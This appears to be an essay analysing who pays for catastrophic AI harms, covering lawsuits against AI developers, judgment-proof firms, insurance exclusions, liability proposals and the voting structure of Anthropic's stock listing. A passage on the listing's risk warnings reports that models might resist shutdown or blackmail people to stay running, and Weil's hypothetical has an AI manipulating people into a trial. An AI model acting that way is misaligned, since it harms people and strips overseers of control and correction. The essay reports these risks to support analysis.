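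Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The president still opposes most new AI regulation, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

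### When a funder or partner can be liable

Owning shares in a developer does not normally make an investor liable for what the developer does, but an investor can be liable for its own conduct. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent company was not liable just because it controlled a subsidiary, but could be if it ran the polluting facility itself.

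Megan Garcia brought the lawsuit that tested this most directly for AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot, and she sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google. Two former Google engineers had founded Character Technologies, and Google provided it with cloud computing and later paid to license its technology and rehire the founders.

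Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of a defective component because it had helped build its own technology into the chatbot. She also alleged that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing by supplying computing power while knowing that the product was dangerous. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let both claims continue, and held that Garcia could treat the app as a product for claims about its design. The judge had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true, so the ruling was not a finding that Google had done anything wrong. Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

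The estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI, Microsoft and unnamed OpenAI investors in a California court in December 2025. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions about her. The estate accuses Microsoft of approving the release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT in 2024 despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. By early 2026 no court had ruled on the claim against Microsoft.

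Both theories depend on what the partner did and knew. In the pathogen case, the venture fund might be liable if its representative on the developer's board heard that a model had failed a safety test and pressed for its release anyway. The index fund did nothing comparable. The host looks more like Google in Garcia's case, but supplying an ordinary service is usually not enough to create liability. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting Islamic State use their platforms, because they had given the group no special help. The host would be more likely to be liable if it had helped to design the planning program or kept serving a customer it knew was making a weapon.

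The estate's theory could discourage partners from reviewing models before release, because a partner that never reviews a model cannot be sued over a bad review. Courts could reduce this problem by asking whether a careful review would have stopped the release, and by protecting partners that objected.

### Why these cases are weak guides

Garcia's lawyers knew which chatbot her son had used and could point to his conversations with it. After a pandemic, investigators might not know who made the pathogen, let alone which model had helped or whether a textbook would have helped as much. A victim's family in another country would have even less chance of finding out.

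The defendants in both lawsuits also ran the chatbots for the public, without an independent deployer, so neither case shows how a jury would divide fault between a developer that failed to block an answer and a software firm that failed to check a customer. In Garcia's case, nobody had used the chatbot to commit a crime, so the court had no reason to decide how far a criminal's act would excuse the companies.

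Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability when the potential sum is enormous or impossible to estimate. A company might also be able to pay for one death or a hundred, but not for a million. A ruling that makes developers take more care with suicidal teenagers may therefore do much less to make them careful about pandemics.

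## Who bears a loss too large for any company to pay?

A court can order a company to pay any sum, but the victims can collect only what the company has. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Its limited liability in practice gives it less reason to prevent that harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage. For that person, the accident is no worse financially than one causing $30,000 of damage, because either would take everything they have.

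The problem affects what companies do as well as how carefully they do it. In another of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The company might not have built the plant if it had to pay for all the damage. Once the plant is running, the company may also spend too little on safety.

### What a developer stands to lose

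Suppose a frontier developer has $100 billion in assets and a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. For comparison, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone $16 trillion.

A precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve the developer's chance of causing the disaster. On average, this would save society $5 billion a year, five times the precaution's cost. But the developer can lose only its $100 billion, so the precaution would save it an average of $50 million a year. A developer that considered only its own finances would skip the precaution.

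Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, where a careful company owes nothing, than under strict liability, where it must pay even if it was careful. The precaution halves the developer's chance of having to pay under strict liability, but eliminates that chance under negligence, as long as the court agrees that the developer took reasonable care. The $1 billion would therefore be worth spending for a developer with more than $2 trillion to lose under strict liability, or more than $1 trillion under negligence.

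Some developers are now worth about that much. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the price of its November share sale. A high share price gives owners a lot to lose, but it does much less to ensure that victims are compensated, because most of that value depends on expected profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out in a day.

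At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers might claim part of what was left. According to Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, lenders whose loans are secured by the company's property are paid first in an American bankruptcy, and victims share what remains with ordinary creditors. A cloud company that had invested in Anthropic would lose the value of its shares, but might still compete with victims to recover what Anthropic owed it for computing power.

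### What shareholders stand to lose

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic were each worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. After a catastrophe, either company could lose its whole stake, but victims could not normally recover anything more from it just because it had owned shares.

An investor that owns 8% of the developer in the example, and nothing else, bears 8% of the cost of the precaution, or $80 million a year. It saves only 8% of the developer's $50 million, or $4 million, so it has the same reason as the developer to skip the precaution.

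Hansmann and Kraakman describe how companies exploit limited liability. Tobacco and hazardous-waste companies put their dangerous work into separate subsidiaries, and after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. A large deployer could set up a subsidiary to sell any product that orders biological materials. Frontier developers already hire a very small company, Irregular, for some of their riskiest work. Irregular could not have paid for a serious disaster, but there is no sign that developers hired it to escape liability, and they could still be liable for their own carelessness.

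Borrowing makes the problem worse, because shareholders who put in less of their own money have less to lose. CNA's *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026) reports that AI companies had issued about $466 billion of bonds so far in 2026, at more than four times the previous year's pace. A bondholder gets no share of extra profits, so it has less reason than a shareholder to want the developer to take risks. But if the loan is secured, the bondholder has less to fear from a lawsuit against the developer.

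### Investors that own a little of everything

An index fund might also own 8% of the developer, but it owns shares in banks, shops and factories as well. A $10 trillion catastrophe would damage all of them. Suppose the fund would lose $500 billion across its portfolio. Halving the chance of the catastrophe would then save it an average of $250 million a year, about three times its share of the cost.

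| | Yearly cost of the precaution | Average yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Developer | $1 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Investor with 8% of the developer and nothing else | $0.08 billion | $0.004 billion |
| Index fund with 8% of the developer | $0.08 billion | $0.25 billion |

Such a fund is a universal owner, an investor so diversified that when one of its holdings damages the economy, the rest of its portfolio loses value. The idea is attractive because universal owners have a selfish reason to want safety, without any change in the law. It also applies to many people, since anyone with a pension in index funds is a universal owner on a small scale.

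Even on these favourable figures, the fund undervalues safety. It bears 8% of the cost of a precaution but only 5% of the harm the precaution would prevent, because most of that harm falls on people and companies outside the fund. It would therefore support a $1 billion precaution only if it saved society more than $1.6 billion. A pandemic that killed a million people in countries with small stock markets might hardly affect the fund's returns.

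The fund also owns shares in the developer's rivals. If customers leave a cautious developer for one of them, the fund recovers some of the lost profit, so caution costs it less than it costs an investor who owns shares only in that developer. But if the rival is just as dangerous, the risk has only moved from one company to the other. The fund does best if every developer adopts the precaution, and may gain nothing from persuading only one.

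The fund also owns companies that buy AI or sell chips. According to CNA, about 44% of an S&P 500 index fund depends on how well AI does. The fund in the example gains a net $0.17 billion a year from the precaution. If the precaution delayed a useful model, and the fund's share of the lost profits at these other companies exceeded that gain, the fund would be better off without the precaution.

Investment managers and savers also have different time horizons. A manager whose clients judge her over five years has about a 0.5% chance of seeing the catastrophe in that time, while the precaution reduces profits every year. A saver who retires in 30 years has about a 3% chance of seeing it before then. The saver has more reason to care about the risk, but the manager usually casts the shareholder votes.

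The manager's fee makes this worse. If her company charges 0.05% of the fund's assets each year, an extra $250 million in the fund earns it $125,000 a year. That might pay for one analyst to question developers about safety, and every other index fund would benefit from the work without paying for it.

A universal owner is also judgment-proof in its own way, since it can't lose more than its whole portfolio. If the portfolio is worth $2 trillion, human extinction is financially only four times as bad for the owner as the $500 billion loss. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* makes fun of the lawyers who have to present the end of civilisation as a risk to investors. If nobody survived to spend their pension, its value would not matter. A pension fund's trustees could still object to the danger because their members want to stay alive, but that is an ordinary moral reason that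 doesn't depend on diversification.

Universal ownership therefore gives investors a fairly good reason to worry about a disaster that damages the economy without destroying it, but only a weak reason to worry about anything much worse.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could help a company pay for more harm than its own assets would cover. An insurer might also refuse to cover a careless company. But since 2025, American insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from many ordinary policies.

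In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published forms that insurers can use to exclude generative AI. The definition in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, which would include the model in the biotechnology firm's planning program. The broadest form excludes injury and property damage as well as claims over advertising.

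By the end of July 2026, insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings to use such exclusions, and 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, and it doesn't show how many businesses have lost protection because it covers filings, not policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal (2026) that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

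The broadest form excludes any claim that arises out of generative AI. Rosanes gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it, but may still find a later claim excluded. The biotechnology firm would fare worse, because nearly any injury claim against it would involve the model.

The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for other kinds of policy, including those that protect company directors from lawsuits. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that such exclusions will spread. A venture fund partner on a developer's board might then have to pay for his own defense if he is sued. That would give him more reason to read the safety reports, but he might resign instead.

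AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 to oppose them. Marsh said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. The same article cites an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. Many deployers may therefore still have cover, though they might have to argue with their insurer about it after a loss.

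Insurers most fear a large number of claims at once. According to aicentral, Aon's Kevin Kalinich said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in one widely used model.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a one-in-1,000 chance a year of losing $10 million through an AI error. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer can expect about one claim a year and will rarely see more than three. A yearly premium of $30,000 from each hospital covers three claims. If every hospital uses the same model and it fails at all of them at once, the insurer will probably go centuries without a claim and then face $10 billion in claims in one year. The average yearly loss is the same in both cases, but that year's $30 million in premiums would pay only 0.3% of the claims.

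Insurers sell only small policies for AI. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that OpenAI had no more than $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and that even this figure was disputed. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using their investors' money to settle lawsuits.

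Anthropic told prospective shareholders much the same in its October 2026 filing. CBS News reported its warning that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. The filing also called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies list every danger they can think of in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence, but the small size of the policies on sale makes it much more credible.

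Deployers that buy AI insurance should check what it covers. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes some policies that cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others that exclude systems the customer cannot explain. The biotechnology firm could lose coverage under the first kind of policy when its supplier replaced the model, and its system might never be covered under the second.

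Insurers can still influence safety, since they often test an AI system before agreeing to cover it. But their influence can also be harmful. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer might sometimes refuse to cover executives after a safety problem that someone had reported internally. An executive who expected this might fix the problem, or might prevent anyone from recording it.

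### Who else could be made to pay

Several proposals would make someone pay for more of the harm than the developer's assets can cover.

| Proposal | Who would pay |
|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers, in return for premiums |
| Punitive damages for near misses | A company that causes a small accident which could have been a catastrophe |
| Shared residual liability | The other frontier developers |
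| Nuclear-style channelling | One operator up to a limit, then the state |
| Pro rata shareholder liability | Shareholders, in proportion to their holdings |

Compulsory insurance is the most familiar of these, because many countries require drivers to have it. A legal requirement makes sense because judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of insurance, 70% of the premium would go towards losses that victims would otherwise bear.

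Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, argues that requiring companies to buy liability insurance tends to make them more careful if the insurer can see what precautions they take, and less careful if it can't. An insurer could easily confirm that the biotechnology firm checks licences before opening accounts, but would find it much harder to tell whether the firm's staff read their alerts properly. Shavell also warns that compulsory insurance may shut out companies with few assets, even some that ought to be in business.

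The amount of cover available is a bigger obstacle. In the earlier example, the firm's $200,000 customer checks cut the yearly chance of a disaster by one in 100,000. That reduction would be worth an average of only $500 a year to an insurer covering the firm for $50 million, the same as it is worth to the firm's owners, so the insurer could not offer a discount large enough to pay for the checks. To justify such a discount, it would have to cover the firm for $20 billion, 400 times Munich Re's limit. The insurer might still insist on the checks because they also prevent smaller losses.

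For investors, premiums would turn a remote danger into a yearly cost. A venture fund choosing between two developers could see which one insurers considered safer, but it would learn little from the price about disasters whose losses exceed the policy's limit.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages before a catastrophe, while the company can still pay. Courts would add these damages to the victims' compensation, as a punishment, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a disaster. The amount would depend on the risk the company had taken.

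In Weil's example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil would add further damages because a more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something far worse.

Whether the method works depends on how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. If the $100 billion developer has about one near miss a year, and 1,000 for each catastrophe, a court could charge it $10 billion per near miss. A precaution that halved both the near misses and the catastrophes would then save the developer $5 billion a year, the same amount it saves society. An investor with 8% of the developer would save $0.4 billion, at a cost of $0.08 billion. If there were only ten near misses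 for each catastrophe, the court would have to charge $1 trillion per near miss, which the developer couldn't pay. Weil accepts that his proposal fails if near misses are rare, and suggests that developers might then need government approval before releasing models.

Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that didn't happen, and two juries' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. A company facing a $10 billion penalty for a small accident also has a strong reason to hide it. The proposal would work better if the law also required reporting and punished concealment heavily.

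This rule would give large deployers good reason to be careful with their agents. The biotechnology firm would have less reason, because the first penalty would bankrupt it and a larger one would make no difference.

### Sharing the bill among developers

Under Friedman's proposal, if a frontier developer could not pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, with riskier ones paying more. American states have a similar arrangement for insurance. When an insurer fails, the surviving insurers pay its customers.

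Each developer would then have a reason to watch its rivals and agree with them on safety standards. Friedman suggests that the law could exempt those agreements from competition rules. Developers might also insure one another, as many large American law firms do, and charge more to those with poor safety practices.

Five developers with $100 billion each would have only $500 billion between them, 5% of the harm. The $1 billion precaution would save the group $0.25 billion a year, so they would have no financial reason to pay for it. Under strict liability, they would need $2 trillion between them for the precaution to be worth its cost. Their combined market value could reach that at recent share prices, since Anthropic alone was worth more than half that amount, but victims could not collect most of it.

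A developer might also take more risks if it expected its rivals to pay. Friedman's simplest answer is that nobody else pays until the responsible developer has spent everything it has. However, he would consider an exception for a developer close to an important safety breakthrough. This exception seems unwise, because any developer in trouble could claim to be close to one. His other suggestions include treating the rivals' payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay.

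Friedman proposes to measure riskiness by computing power, model size, revenue and similar factors. These mostly measure how big a developer is, so a careful company with a large model could owe more than a reckless one with a small model. The arrangement also depends on ordinary liability law. If victims could not prove that the first developer was liable, the others would owe nothing.

Deployers would not have to contribute, but developers might press them all to make the same checks. This would help the biotechnology firm, whose rejected customers could no longer go to a less careful rival. A venture fund with all its money in a cautious developer would have to worry about reckless developers too, so it might support common rules that it now opposes because of their cost.

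### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear law deals with the same problem by channelling liability to the plant's operator, who is liable for an accident even if a supplier was at fault, so victims know whom to sue. In return, the law may cap what the operator owes, and the state may pay some or all of the rest. The American version began with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability and helps victims get compensation more quickly.

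According to Hindustan Times, some industry officials already want the American government to guarantee AI companies' liabilities. Victims of a pandemic would benefit because they would not have to prove how the fault was divided between the developer and a software firm.

But a cap gives the operator less reason to be careful. If the law limited the $100 billion developer's liability to $20 billion, the precaution would save it only $10 million a year, a fifth of what it saves without the cap. Weil argues that a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims rather than prevent the disaster. He adds that strict rules can make up for the weaker incentive at nuclear plants, because regulators know how to make a plant safe, but nobody knows how to write such rules for frontier AI.

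He also claims that the cap and the rules together almost entirely stifled nuclear power. That is a poor argument against the cap alone, because the cap should have made plants cheaper to build.

The state could restore the incentive by charging for its promise to pay. A fair fee for the developer in the example would be nearly $10 billion a year, falling to about $5 billion once it took the precaution. Setting the fee would be hard, because no one knows the real probability and every developer would lobby for a low estimate.

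Channelling would weaken deployers' incentives to be careful. If the developer were the operator, the biotechnology firm would owe nothing even if it had ignored an obvious criminal, and would lose what little financial reason it has to check its customers. The law could fix this by letting the developer recover money from careless deployers. Investors would gain most from a cheap state guarantee, because they would keep the profits while taxpayers covered the largest losses.

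### Sending shareholders the bill

Hansmann and Kraakman would end shareholders' limited liability for claims by people the company injures, but keep it for claims by lenders and suppliers, who can negotiate their terms. Under their rule of pro rata liability, if the damages are more than the company can pay, each shareholder owes part of the remainder in proportion to its holding.

The developer in the example could not pay $9.9 trillion of the harm, so an investor with an 8% stake would owe $792 billion of it. An investor with that much money would save an average of $0.4 billion a year if the developer adopted the precaution, so it would want the developer to do so. But an investor whose only asset is its $8 billion stake could not pay. Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge that their rule only moves the limit from what the company owns to what its shareholders own. The shareholders' assets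 may still be too small to cover a catastrophe.

An index fund's bill might fall on the people whose savings it manages. If 10 million of them shared it equally, each would owe $79,200, and some may never have heard of the company. Investors would also try to avoid liability, perhaps by lending to developers instead of buying shares, or by selling their shares to someone who couldn't pay. Hansmann and Kraakman think the conventional arguments for limited liability fail, but concede that the choice of liability rule depends on facts that are hard to establish.

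Owners of a deployer would face the same rule. The biotechnology firm's founders could lose their homes if a customer used the firm's program to make a pathogen, so they would probably want the customer checks. A large company would also gain less by putting a dangerous product in a subsidiary, because the parent would have to pay as the shareholder.

LoPucki objects in *Against Limited Liability* that collecting from every shareholder would take thousands of lawsuits. He would instead hold liable whoever controlled the company when the wrong occurred, whether or not they owned shares. They could not escape liability by selling before the harm appeared. The index fund would owe nothing, and a strategic investor like Amazon, which has no seat on Anthropic's board, probably wouldn't either. The people who run the developer would risk their personal fortunes, which might well make them more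 careful, but even the richest founders could pay only a small part of $10 trillion.

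## What do investors know and control?

LoPucki proposes that the law make whoever controls a developer pay for a catastrophe. A court would first have to decide who controls the developer, and the size of an investor's stake is a poor guide. Amazon has billions of dollars invested in Anthropic but no votes, while the seven founders, who own roughly an eighth of the shares, can outvote everyone else. Investors also differ in how much they learn about the developer, and some learn it too late to act.

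### Six kinds of investor

In the hypothetical case, the venture fund's partner on the developer's board can ask why a model failed a safety test. Her fund probably bought preferred shares, which often let holders veto a sale of the company, a new class of shares or changes to the charter, the document that sets out shareholders' rights. They rarely let holders veto a product release. When a company lists on a stock exchange, preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones and the vetoes end. The fund therefore has the most influence while the developer is still private and needs its money or consent.

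In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve majority voting power for the founders, according to The News International's *Anthropic IPO: Co-founders push for majority voting power* (2026). Its early investors could have asked for something in return, such as a safety committee with power to stop a release. But they had a great deal to gain from a quick listing. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites an estimate that one of them, ICONIQ Capital, held a stake worth about $30 billion.

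A strategic investor learns about the developer by doing business with it. A chipmaker sees the developer's next order before the public hears about its next model, and a cloud company can test the models it sells. Such an investor may be hard to refuse even if it has no votes. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned in its filing that the big cloud companies could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing power. This leverage is greatest before the two sides sign a supply contract, or when chips are scarce.

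A lender gets the developer's accounts and forecasts, and the loan agreement usually includes covenants, which are promises such as a limit on further borrowing. If the developer breaks one, the lender can often demand immediate repayment. Anthropic told investors that slow growth could raise the risk of default, because its income depends on how much customers use its models while many of its costs are fixed. A lender therefore has the most power when the developer is short of cash. This is bad for safety, because a worried lender will probably want the developer to sell more rather than spend another month testing.

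An underwriter is a bank that sells a company's new shares to investors. Its staff and lawyers question the executives and read contracts that the public never sees, partly because American law can make the bank liable for false statements in the prospectus unless it investigated properly. The bank can also refuse to sell the shares. But the investigation checks whether the prospectus is accurate, so a bank can honestly sell shares in a company whose prospectus warns of disaster. The bank also earns its fee only if the sale happens. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each made more than $110 million from Anthropic's listing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

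An active public shareholder, such as a fund manager who picks companies, knows mostly what the company publishes. She can vote, ask for a meeting or sell. An index fund has the same information and votes, but it cannot sell a company's shares over a safety decision while the company stays in the index. It also cannot buy shares in a company outside the index. Anthropic was not yet in the S&P 500 when it listed, so a fund that copies that index held none of its shares.

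| Investor | What it learns | Votes and vetoes | When its leverage is greatest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund with a board seat | Board papers and executives' reports | A board vote, and vetoes over some financial decisions | Before a funding round or a listing |
| Strategic investor | Orders, usage and sometimes its own tests | Often few or none | Before it signs a supply contract |
| Lender | Accounts and forecasts | No shareholder vote; can enforce the loan's terms | Before lending, and after a default |
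| Underwriter | Private documents and interviews | Can refuse to sell the shares | Just before the sale |
| Active public shareholder | Published information and meetings | Votes in proportion to its shares | Before buying, or in a close vote |
| Index fund | Published information and meetings | Votes in proportion to its shares | In a close vote |

### A queue for Anthropic's shares

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and trading began on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the sale had raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company. Most press reports put the total at about $81 billion, which leaves out extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. Seven strategic partners also bought $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price: Google, Microsoft, the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron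 and Nvidia, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC.

About half of the institutions that applied for shares got none, according to The Irish Times, and small investors got only 15% of the offering. The price rose as much as 39% on the first day and closed at $97.17, up 17%. At that price the company was worth $1.3 trillion, or about $1.75 trillion counting shares that employees may receive later.

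Investors can normally bargain before they hand over their money, but in Anthropic's share sale, a fund that made stricter safety tests a condition of buying would have lost its place to a buyer that didn't. Investors probably won't get another chance soon. The Irish Times reports that the sale left Anthropic with about $230 billion in cash and that the company doesn't expect to sell new shares again for the foreseeable future. Anthropic also expects to borrow more easily now that it is public, so future lenders may have more say than future shareholders.

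### How 50.1% works

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
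| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote comes from a single share, whose weight adjusts to keep that proportion however many shares Anthropic issues later. Each of the seven founders also owns about 3.2% of Class A, which adds 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering*. If all seven voted the same way, they would cast 61.3% of the votes, leaving 38.7% for everyone else.

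Buyers paid $93.5 billion for the 1.127 billion Class A shares sold in Anthropic's offering. Those shares carry about 7.6% of the vote and make up about 15% of all Class A shares. The total must be about 7.4 billion, based on the 237 million that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owns after the sale.

The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the 50.1%, so any four of them control it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning that the public cannot swing an election "regardless of how they vote". But Libnanews' *Anthropic: Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?* explains that if the founders can't reach a majority, perhaps because one has left and the other six are split, the 50.1% generally follows the votes of Class A holders. Public shareholders could then decide the matter, though the founders also own more than a fifth of Class A.

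A strategic partner's non-voting shares generally convert to Class A shares when it sells them to an outsider. Google, for example, cannot vote its Class N shares, but it can sell them to a buyer who can vote. Such sales dilute the votes of other public shareholders but do not reduce the founders' 50.1%.

The trust is a separate source of power. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they choose most of the board, although they do not run the business. Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, points out that the founders and the employees can together overrule the trust (Mowshowitz). He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general and not one for AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White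 House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

The founders' special share lasts until fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. After a further 450 days, Anthropic takes the share back without payment. The trust would still choose most of the directors after that, but the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders who wanted different directors would have to wait for each group's term to end.

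### What a shareholder could do about a dangerous release

Suppose a pension fund owns $10 million of Class A shares and believes that Anthropic is about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The fund would have about seven of every million votes.

A fund that invests in an AI developer might not learn of a bad safety result before the model is released. Developers usually publish their safety results on release day, and American securities law imposes no general duty to announce a bad result earlier. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, but the fund takes no part in those decisions.

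If it did find out, the fund could try to put a proposal to the annual meeting, but the meeting might be months away and such proposals usually do not bind the board. The founders could defeat the proposal even if every other shareholder supported it. The fund could not replace the directors either, because the trust chooses most of them and the founders' votes decide the rest.

The fund might do better in court, though it would probably lose if the board had read the test and judged the benefits to be worth the danger. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and against a stated purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over that balance if they own at least 2%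 of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The fund easily qualifies. But directors generally meet their duty if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision and reach a result that some sensible person could approve.

People who own no shares cannot bring this kind of case. Someone living next to the laboratory where a customer grows the pathogen could not sue over Anthropic's duty to humanity, although a shareholder with $2 million in stock could.

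The fund could also sell its $10 million of shares. That is about 0.01% of the $86 billion worth of Anthropic's shares that changed hands on the first day of trading. The buyer would get the votes and might care less about the danger.

The same barriers also stop shareholders who want less caution. If the board delays a profitable model for six months of testing, a hedge fund cannot force it to release the model sooner. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic told buyers in its filing to expect decisions that may conflict with their financial interests.

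### Ninety-three pages of warnings

Before listing in the United States, a company must describe the main risks to anyone who buys its shares. Anthropic used 93 of the 335 pages in its filing for this, while SpaceX, which also develops AI, had used 38 of more than 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares word counts. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, and Meta's had 15,600. The second-longest in the comparison, at 50,400 words, is from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. The length of a risk section therefore seems to reflect lawyers' caution about a new technology as well as the technology's danger.

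Anthropic warned that AI could threaten humanity if people misuse it, copy it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with too much autonomy. It said its models might resist being shut down, blackmail people to keep themselves running, or improve too fast for the company to test them properly. Anthropic also uses its models to help build new ones, and warned that a flaw could pass from one generation to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reports.

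Much of the wording presents these dangers as risks to the company. Mint quotes a passage that lists safety incidents, regulation, damage to Anthropic's reputation and harm to its business as the consequences of releasing models without adequate safeguards. The law requires this focus, since the document exists to inform buyers. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly and plays down both the danger and how much it would give up to avoid it. If he is right, investors had some influence on a company they can't outvote, because Anthropic was trying to sound normal to them.

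A buyer can use the warnings to ask better questions, pay less or stay away, but the warnings don't include the likelihood of the events they describe. "Could" can mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten million. In September, an Anthropic employee put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor. Someone who thought the shares had a 10% chance of becoming worthless and were otherwise worth $83 would have valued them at $74.70. That is within the price range Anthropic first proposed, so even someone that pessimistic could have taken part in the sale.

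Buyers may have had reason to ignore extinction altogether because, like universal owners, they would not be alive to bear the financial loss. They would have more use for information about smaller disasters, which could bankrupt the company but leave its shareholders alive.

A buyer who loses money because the prospectus was false can sue, though complete and candid warnings make such a lawsuit harder to win. Other people can read the prospectus but don't get this protection. A patient who owns no shares and is treated in a hospital that runs on Claude hasn't agreed to the risk, and none of the offering's $93.5 billion is set aside for her. The warnings would help her lawyers show that a catastrophe was foreseeable, and they might also help campaigners. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and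 other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that the technology might outpace safety. He called this a governance problem. Disclosure does little to solve such a problem, because people learn about a decision but get no say in it.

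### When OpenAI's investors wanted their chief executive back

OpenAI's history suggests that investors without votes can still get the outcome they want. On 17 November 2023, the non-profit board that then controlled the business dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

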